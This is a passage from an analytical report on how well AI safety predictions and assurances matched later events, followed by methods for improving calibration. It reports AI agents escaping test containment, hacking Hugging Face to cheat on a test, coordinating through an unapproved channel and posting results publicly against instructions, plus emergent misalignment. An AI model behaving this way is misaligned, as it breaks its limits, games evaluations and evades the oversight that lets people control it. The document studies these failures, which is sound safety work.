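Assessing the outcomes also required judgement. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Some coauthors thought that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming the task, although the published definition of gaming excluded it. A resolution rule fixed before the runs would have settled that disagreement. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced most of the failures, so they were not specific to one model.

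### Predicting an alignment result

The best-known survey of predictions in alignment research concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions.

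Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who did not know the results. According to Evans, quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, respondents rated how surprising each result would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans.

When the paper came out, a number of people online said they had expected the result all along, but Evans could point to researchers who had predicted otherwise in the survey, before seeing it. Without predictions recorded in advance, nobody can tell whether people foresaw a result or only think they did in hindsight.

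Other researchers have since drawn strong conclusions from the survey. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats it as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding", and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes it as a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. Evans more modestly called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

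The survey is weaker evidence about calibration than these descriptions suggest. A rating of "highly surprising" could mean a probability of 10% or of 0.1%, and even a calibrated person should sometimes be surprised. Measuring discrimination would require comparing the ratings of the real results with those of the alternatives. The team also ran the survey because they already had a striking result. Researchers who get the result everyone expected have little reason to ask whether anyone foresaw it, so surveys of this kind will tend to show experts failing to predict results.

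The effect also depended on details that respondents could not have been expected to consider. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. The paper also notes that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen after seeing the responses, because those responses were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but traced most of the apparent improvement to differences in response length.

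A researcher who predicted "no broad misalignment" would have been wrong about GPT-4o but right about most of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's test. Other training data produce broad misalignment more reliably, including in smaller models. Knowing that the effect exists is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular training run will produce it.

Developers have since run into the same difficulty by accident. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic trained some internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could measure dangerous abilities. The models also developed some malicious tendencies, which Anthropic had not intended and did not notice at first.

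### "I expect this safeguard to work"

None of these studies collected researchers' forecasts of whether a safeguard would hold, so applying their findings to safeguards takes some inference. But the findings suggest questions to ask a researcher who says, "I expect this safeguard to work."

A researcher's prediction that a safeguard will work is weaker evidence if the researcher often predicted success for safeguards that failed. Suppose three in ten new safeguards survive an outside attack. If their designers expected success for 90% of the survivors and 80% of the failures, hearing a designer say "I expect it to work" should raise the estimate only from 30% to about 33%. If they expected success for 90% of the survivors but only 20% of the failures, it should raise the estimate to about 66%. For difficult comparisons, the results of Wen and colleagues are a reason to start nearer the first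 case, unless the designer's past written predictions show a better ability to tell successes from failures.

Researchers can also misjudge a safeguard if they haven't seen what happens without it. A team that has gone six months without an incident may credit its filter when the real reason is that few people attacked. Like the developers who never saw how long a task would have taken without AI, the team has nothing to compare its experience with. It can get a comparison by trying the same kinds of attack on test copies of the system, with the filter randomly switched on or off.

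A researcher's expectation may also cover only the behaviour that the training targets. Training a model to refuse one kind of request may work as intended and still change its behaviour elsewhere, as training on insecure code did. A researcher who is rightly confident about the target behaviour has no reason to be equally confident about side effects, and should give a separate probability for them.

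Pessimistic forecasts, such as a critic's prediction that a safeguard will fail, need the same checks as optimistic ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, most coauthors expected agents to get stuck on errors and to cherry-pick results, and they were wrong on both counts. Subtracting a fixed amount from every optimistic forecast would not have corrected these mistakes.

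## Safety claims and warnings checked against later events

Incidents and later tests can show whether a developer's assurance or a critic's warning was right. This evidence is more direct than benchmark scores, but few of these assurances and warnings included a number, and many were so vague that no event could contradict them.

### Failures that internal tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had limited, monitored access to it. The model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not captured, such as posting results on a public site after staff had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single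 actions. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI had not published a forecast of how the model would behave, so its calibration cannot be scored numerically. By giving staff access, the company implied that it considered the risk acceptable, and the failures show that the tests behind this judgement had gaps. But OpenAI also limited access and monitored what happened, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been sure of its tests. The episode is therefore better evidence that the tests were incomplete than that OpenAI was overconfident in them.

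The same account included a new assurance that OpenAI had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access several weeks earlier. OpenAI had also replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures. OpenAI didn't report the number of cases or the share caught, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

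On the day this assurance appeared, OpenAI's investigators linked the company's models to a break-in at another company. The assurance may still be literally true, because it concerned internal use under the new safeguards, and the break-in came from tests run without them. But it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a description of how well OpenAI was containing its models.

### The Hugging Face incident

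In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on very hard hacking tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release.

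METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, independently investigated the models' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

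The most basic claim was that the environment would contain the models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but did not publish a probability that it would contain them. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement, on 21 July, it still called the environment "highly isolated", although the models had already left it. The phrase is no use as a prediction if it can still apply after an escape. The escape could have counted as evidence against a forecast such as "There is a 1% chance that any model will reach the internet during these tests".

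Tests by a safeguard's own designers are often too weak. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in the tests their designers reported.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unapproved channel and found some cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected system. The tests then resumed, which implied that the repair was good enough, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

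The leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI officials as "caught unaware". It is hard to say how confident OpenAI as a whole was, because some employees had evidence that should have lowered anyone's confidence, but it did not reach the people deciding whether to continue. Training those leaders to give better probabilities would not have brought them that evidence.

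A second claim concerned what the models could do. On 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had not completed such an attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating would have required safeguards during development as well as at release.

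The incident does not clearly refute the rating. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the system card doesn't define "hardened" precisely enough to settle whether Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did say the incident implied that the abilities measured in tests also apply in real-world settings. On 6 August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave updated versions of the model the same High rating. That rating may have been correct, but OpenAI had not said in advance what kind of real attack would lead it to change the rating.

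OpenAI was more cautious in the launch announcement than the rating alone suggests, warning that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also reported in the system card that Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor did, although "absolute rates remain low". A low rate per task can still produce many incidents when thousands of agents are running.

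After the incident, OpenAI stated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Monitoring had not been running on these tests. OpenAI's claim is useful evidence that switching monitoring on would have helped, but the company had refined its techniques during the investigation using what it learned about the agents' behaviour. An incident is easier to detect once it has been studied, so the result does not show how well the system would detect a different one. METR and Redwood did not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

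### Assurances after the pauses

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. It acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every run in which models used tools. The new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company's willingness to accept delays and devote computing power to monitoring is better evidence that it takes a risk seriously than the wording of its announcements.

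OpenAI also gave an unusually specific assurance in the announcement, that it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromised task or supporting service could give unauthorised access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, 33 days later, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training again.

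The August statement was not specific enough to tell whether OpenAI broke a promise. "Designed so that" describes an aim, and OpenAI was still moving work to the new controls. If OpenAI had listed the environments already covered and given a probability that none would fail before the end of September, the escape would have been enough to answer the question.

Anthropic's public response to the August pause was even harder to score. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's claim that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviours that might require such a pause. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents in which their models hacked real systems during tests. Although "prevent" sounds absolute, Anthropic can decide after each incident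 whether it was the kind that would require a pause. The company gave a fuller argument in its August risk report, which outside reviewers examined.

### Safety forecasts with numbers

OpenAI has also made safety forecasts that can be scored, using a method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new replies show a particular fault, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, it measures how often the same fault occurs in real conversations.

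*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before measuring the results. Across several releases, including some for which it made the predictions retrospectively, the median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half. It also did better than two simpler methods, one that used deliberately difficult prompts and one that assumed the old model's rates would continue.

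This is the best record of any safety claim discussed here, but it covers only common faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault could occur 400 times a day and still be under that limit. The typical error given in the published summary shows that the estimates were fairly accurate. The summary does not report how often the true values fell within any stated ranges, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI was appropriately confident in its estimates.

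OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not score them. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation method too much to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future. A developer can improve its method and still score its old forecasts if it keeps a copy of the original measuring procedure and runs it again after release.

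### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants were asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

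Because the question named a test and a standard of comparison, we can tell that most participants were wrong by five years or more. They expected slower progress than occurred. The summary gives the distribution of their median dates but not how often their individual ranges included the actual date, so we cannot tell whether those ranges were also too narrow.

The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If those answers are taken literally, the o3 result should have raised the experts' estimate fivefold. But when the institute surveyed a panel of 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels and definitions differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. People may also exaggerate how much a hypothetical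 result would change their minds, and the experts in the first survey may have treated an early success on the virology test as a sign that AI in general was progressing very fast.

The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two precautions together would remove about 90% of the risk added by AI.

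The later survey tested a prediction about practical help. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts of the share who would complete all three tasks with the results:

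| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference between its two arms. If the arms were about equal in size, their percentages represent five and four people. With so few successes, the true rate for novices using AI could plausibly be as high as 13%, which is still below the superforecasters' 16% and far below the overall median of 27%. The superforecasters came closest, but with groups this small, chance could explain their lead over the experts.

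Active Site used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed, so developers' precautions do not easily explain the result. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Experts thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The trial's results contrast similarly with those of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with AI assistance.

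*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the research available at the time did not support the idea that public language models could significantly increase biological risk through information and planning. The laboratory trial, which used models from the following summer, is consistent with this. But the conclusion was about the models of 2024 and doesn't show that later ones are safe. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that SecureBio tested the model and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

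In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading without human help, and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous abilities and asked professional forecasters when future models would have them. The forecasters' median dates ranged from about 2025 to 2029.

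The hacking forecasts look reasonable so far. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hacking competition challenges that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. This falls within the forecast window, but OpenAI used different challenges and rules, so the result only shows that progress was not obviously faster or slower than the forecasters expected. Scoring the forecasts properly would require running current models on DeepMind's original tests.

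### Warnings that did not come true on time

The best-known early warning from an AI developer came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

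OpenAI gave no probability or date for these harms and said it was unsure whether withholding GPT-2 was right, so it would be unfair to score the decision as a confident prediction of disaster. A precaution can be sensible even if the harm is unlikely. OpenAI's wording could be read as a warning about GPT-2 in particular or about language models in general. Many people remember the episode as a false alarm, and the warning was at least greatly exaggerated if it was about GPT-2. It has held up better as a warning about language models in general, since people now use more capable ones for all of these purposes.

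The delay may have prevented harm, as its defenders can argue, by giving others time to prepare. But two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019, and OpenAI released its own that November. If the delay had been the main thing preventing serious misuse of GPT-2, we would expect to have seen that misuse soon after the release. A stronger defence is that the delay had few downsides and let the company practise for more dangerous models. That may justify the decision, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

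If a warning leads to a precaution and a year then passes without the harm, that outcome is compatible both with the critic's claim that the precaution worked and with the company's claim that there was never any danger, unless someone forecast the harm in advance. The critic can prepare for this dispute by giving two forecasts with the warning, one of the harm with the precaution and one without it. A company can do the same for a planned safeguard.

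Some warnings are hard to check even after the event they concern. Before the 2024 US presidential election, many people warned that AI-generated disinformation could influence the result. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security later found no evidence that it had measurably done so. The Centre said this was mainly because there was too little data on how such material affects voters, so the harm may have been small or may have gone unmeasured.

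### Fields with longer records

Some older technologies have been used often enough to test the risk estimates that engineers and managers gave for them. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's risk estimates for the presidential commission on the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

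The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* in 2003. If every flight had the same independent risk, the two estimates imply:

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 39% |

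The shuttle's full record, which includes two losses, discredits the managers' figure. Even someone who initially thought it 1,000 times as credible as the engineers' figure should now favour the engineers' by more than 200 to 1. But the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', so managers who took those flights as proof of safety gave them far too much weight. An AI company that has released 24 models without a disaster has equally weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100 per release.

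Feynman found that the managers' figure did not come from flight data. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. He asked whether this meant that it *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it estimates how safe its system is from how safe the system needs to be.

The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also far too optimistic when the shuttle was new. NASA later reconstructed the risk using everything it had learned, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the program. AI developers replace their models every few months, so most of their systems are new in the way the shuttle was on those early flights.

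The record of nuclear reactors is less clear. The Rasmussen report of 1975, the US reactor safety study discussed under narrow ranges, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not determine whether the report's probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the report had greatly understated their error ranges, a form of overconfidence called overprecision.

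The following March, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for a total of roughly 500 years, so at the predicted rate the chance of at least one meltdown was only 2% or 3%. But this calculation stops the count immediately after an accident, which exaggerates the accident rate. Power reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 years in total, long enough to expect one meltdown at the Rasmussen rate. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If that rate were correct, there would be three or more about 8% of the time.

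The result also depends on which accidents are counted. Counting each of the three Fukushima meltdowns separately brings the number of damaged cores to five, but they were not independent because a single tsunami caused all three. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the Rasmussen report did not cover. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time at the predicted rate. Including partial meltdowns at early experimental plants would make the prediction look worse. The true rate was probably higher than predicted, perhaps by a factor of two to five, but the evidence is much weaker than it is against the shuttle managers. AI developers who count "serious incidents" will face similar choices about what to include.

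### Which claims enter the record

People hear about safeguards mostly when they fail. Suppose a company runs 50 independent test environments and correctly gives each a 99% chance of containing its models for a year. There is a 39% chance that at least one will fail. If one did, outsiders would read about the escape but not about the 49 environments that worked, even though the company's estimate was correct. OpenAI's escapes in July and September show that its containment was inadequate, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many comparable tests it ran and how many other escapes it found.

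According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR has also documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Better logs would reduce the bias towards dramatic cases, but dozens of incidents could mean a high failure rate or a very low one, depending on the number of runs. Companies would also need to record how many runs there were, how many they monitored, and what assurances staff gave beforehand, including those that proved correct.

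News reports select warnings differently from reassurances. When a feared harm does not occur, there is usually no event to report, and people forget the warning unless it was as famous as the one about GPT-2. When a disaster happens, journalists look for someone who predicted it. A record built from news reports will therefore tend to make people who gave reassurances look more overconfident than they were, and people who gave warnings look better calibrated than they were.

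Public statements may also differ from private beliefs. A developer has commercial and legal reasons to sound reassuring, and a campaigner may gain attention by sounding alarmed. An official who writes "low risk" might privately put the chance of an accident at 0.1% or at 10%. If the official believed 10%, a later accident would be weak evidence of overconfidence, although the statement could still have misled people who relied on it.

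## Methods for improving one person's estimates

People who have been too sure of their estimates can practise estimating, answer a differently worded question, or work through the reasons they might be wrong. All three methods are meant to reduce confidence, which helps only people who had too much of it. When the estimate is a range, it can start to contain the true value because it is wider or because its centre has moved closer to the truth, but only the extra width corrects overprecision.

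### Practice with feedback

In ordinary calibration training, people answer many questions, give a probability with each answer, and then see a summary of how often they were right at each level of confidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1980 with 11 sessions of 200 questions. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first summary, and three sessions produced much the same result as 11. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

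People seem to need a summary of their results over many questions to become better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites research in which people did not improve when they only learned the right answer after each question, or when a proper scoring rule rewarded them for honest probabilities. A single answer is little evidence of how miscalibrated someone is, and a good estimate often takes 100 or more. Most training programmes, including one that Stone and colleagues published in 2023, combine personal feedback with expert teaching, which makes them expensive to run for many people.

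The largest test on real forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The project gave some of its volunteers a course in probability, common biases and the use of comparable past cases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour, but over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% better than the control group's. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

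Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that training and working in teams each improved calibration and discrimination. Over three years of the tournament, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and training reduced the gap. But the forecasters kept answering questions that later resolved, so we can't tell from these results how long the benefits of an hour of training would last without such practice, or which part of the course helped. We also don't know whether the training would have widened their ranges for quantities, because they mostly gave probabilities for events.

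*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested a cheaper kind of training. First, 300 novices judged 100 images of blood cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI predictions. The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which greatly understated its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities the researchers had corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its answers, without probabilities.

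Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The slope in their log-odds model rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. When they said 95%, the true frequency was about 73% before the training and about 83% after it. Their calibration error fell by about a third, but they improved no more than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They had apparently copied the AI's general level of certainty, so someone who was already cautious might become underconfident. A simple formula applied to their answers could have made the same correction. The test took place in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

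### Why feedback at work often fails

Software developers who estimate how long a job will take are the closest well-studied match to AI researchers. They forecast technical work that is partly new and often their own, while managers and clients wait for an answer. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, examined three industrial projects whose staff had estimated minimum and maximum hours for each activity and considered values outside that range very unlikely. The actual effort fell within the range only 33%, 44% and 21% of the time in the three projects. In 13 student projects, ranges meant to contain the actual effort 90% of the time did so 62% of the time on average.

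Few of the professionals could have discovered this from their own records. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects, and about 30% of them had used ranges for individual activities. Only three had logged the actual hours in a form that could be compared with the ranges.

In Gruschke and Jørgensen's *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, five student programmers each completed 14 to 18 small tasks, and ten professionals each completed five larger ones. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take and how likely the actual time was to be within 10% of that estimate. They learned the actual time as soon as they finished, which is feedback developers usually lack.

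The students gave an average probability of 50% for their first five tasks and 43% for their last five, but their hit rates were 16% and 8%. The professionals' average rose from 56% on the first three tasks to 62% on the last two. Their hit rate also rose, from 7% to 35%, probably because they were getting to know the software they were changing. One professional never came within 10% of an estimate but gave probabilities of 70%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%.

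Interviews with the students suggest some reasons. They counted a task as a success if it ended a few minutes outside the range, and they often dismissed large overruns as exceptions. The professionals may also have thought they had learned enough from their mistakes to make the next estimate accurate. The three students who based their confidence on past errors or hit rates showed more signs of learning than the two who relied mostly on feeling. With only five students, this is weak evidence that keeping records helps.

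In a related experiment, half of 20 software professionals spent at least 30 minutes after each task analysing their errors and writing down lessons. Their later estimates were no more accurate than those of the other half, and their confidence was no more realistic. In a follow-up with 83 professionals, people judged uncertainty more realistically after seeing feedback on someone else's estimates than after seeing the same feedback on their own. A safety team could therefore show researchers a similar team's anonymous record before asking for their forecasts.

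### Asking about a fixed range

People often seem to ignore the confidence level when asked for a range. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to give a range for the same programming task, with each of four groups assigned a different confidence level: 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in the other three. If the 50% ranges were the right width and errors followed a normal curve, the 99% ranges should have been 3.1 times as wide as the estimate. *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* describes a similar result with software developers, whose 98% ranges were almost the same as other developers' 80% ranges. The width of such ranges may reflect inattention to the confidence level rather than how sure people felt.

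One remedy is to have someone else choose a range and ask the estimator how likely the outcome is to fall within it. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 29 software professionals received either this kind of question or the usual request for a 90% range. After ten training tasks, they estimated 30 more, with feedback after each. The group giving 90% ranges approached calibration slowly. Their ranges contained the actual effort 64% of the time on the first ten of the 30 tasks and 81% on the last ten. The other group, who gave the probability that the effort would be between half and double their estimate, were close to calibrated throughout. Their average probability was 73% on the first ten tasks, when the effort fell within those limits 67% of the time, and 71% on the last ten, when it did so 73% of the time.

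Jørgensen then compared the two questions on ordinary projects at two companies. On 47 projects, estimators' 90% ranges contained the actual effort 74% of the time. On another 23, estimators gave the probability that the actual effort would be more than half the estimate and the probability that it would be less than double. These probabilities averaged 88%, and the predictions were correct 87% of the time.

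The 87% counts each limit separately, so it is not directly comparable with the 74%. A project that breaks either limit is outside the range, so about 74% of these projects stayed inside both. An average confidence of 88% in each limit implies 76% confidence in the whole range (0.88 + 0.88 − 1). The two groups' ranges were therefore right about equally often, but one group claimed 90% confidence and the other, in effect, 76%.

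The new question corrected people's overall confidence but did not improve their central estimates. It also didn't help them identify the riskier projects, since the link between confidence and accuracy was equally weak with both questions. Jørgensen suggests the new question fits how people remember past work. A manager may recall that about one project in ten ran over by more than half. That memory directly answers "How likely is an overrun of more than 50%?", but turning it into a 90% limit takes more steps.

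An AI company could ask, "How likely is it that outside testers will get more than 5% of their attacks past this filter?" The company should base the percentage on the decision it faces, for example by using the failure rate above which it would not release the system.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

Another method makes the forecaster consider the whole range of possible values. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) calls it Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The organiser divides all possible values into bins, and the forecaster gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A computer then builds a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and repeatedly adding the more probable of the two neighbouring bins. If the last bin would push the total above 90%, the computer includes only part of it.

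Suppose the team from the first section, which gave a 90% range of 2% to 6% for the share of attacks that would get through its filter, fills in these bins:

| Attacks that get through | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–2% | 12% |
| 2–4% | 30% |
| 4–6% | 24% |
| 6–8% | 14% |
| 8–10% | 9% |
| 10–12% | 6% |
| 12–14% | 3% |
| over 14% | 2% |

The team's own answers give its original range only a 54% chance (30 + 24). The computer starts with the 2–4% bin and adds 4–6%, 6–8%, 0–2% and 8–10%, for a total of 89%. To reach 90%, it adds a sixth of the width of the 10–12% bin, which holds six percentage points. The resulting 90% range is 0% to about 10.3%. If outside testers then measure 9%, this range has an interval score of about 10, against 64 for the original range (lower is better). The table also shows an 11% chance that more than 10% of attacks will get through, which the original range could not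 show.

Haran and colleagues compared the bins with direct requests for a 90% range:

| Quantity | People | Hit rate, direct range | Hit rate, bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

Using bins did not bring the centres of the ranges closer to the truth in any of the three experiments. The 88% result is weak evidence of perfect calibration because the Pittsburgh temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F, so 103 people were forecasting almost the same outcome. The third experiment is a better test because it used 16 different dates. In that experiment, the bins removed a little under two-thirds of the shortfall from 90%.

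People also gave wider direct ranges after using the bins, which suggested that they had learned to think more broadly. But in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) ran a cleaner test of this effect and couldn't reproduce it. They also suspected that the bins widen ranges partly because people feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, even for outcomes they consider impossible. To check, they asked people for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and then asked everyone how likely the guess was to be right or close.

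Across ten preregistered studies, filling in the bins usually made people more confident in their guesses and sometimes made no difference. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points teams would score. Their guesses were within five points 38% of the time, but on average they estimated a 60% chance of being that close. Fans who had filled in bins gave a probability about four percentage points higher than fans who had not. Confidence rose by a similar amount in a study of 1,816 people predicting other people's preferences, even when participants filled in the bins before making a guess. Hu and Simmons conclude that allocating probabilities tends to reinforce what people already believe.

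Hu and Simmons still found that bins produced wider ranges than direct requests in most of their comparisons. A laboratory that needs a range for planning can benefit from the method, but wider ranges don't necessarily mean that the forecaster has become more open to being wrong. The organiser's choice of bins also affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people given 20 bins instead of ten used only about one and a half times as many, so their ranges were narrower. Asking two similar groups with different bins would show how much the choice of bins affects the width.

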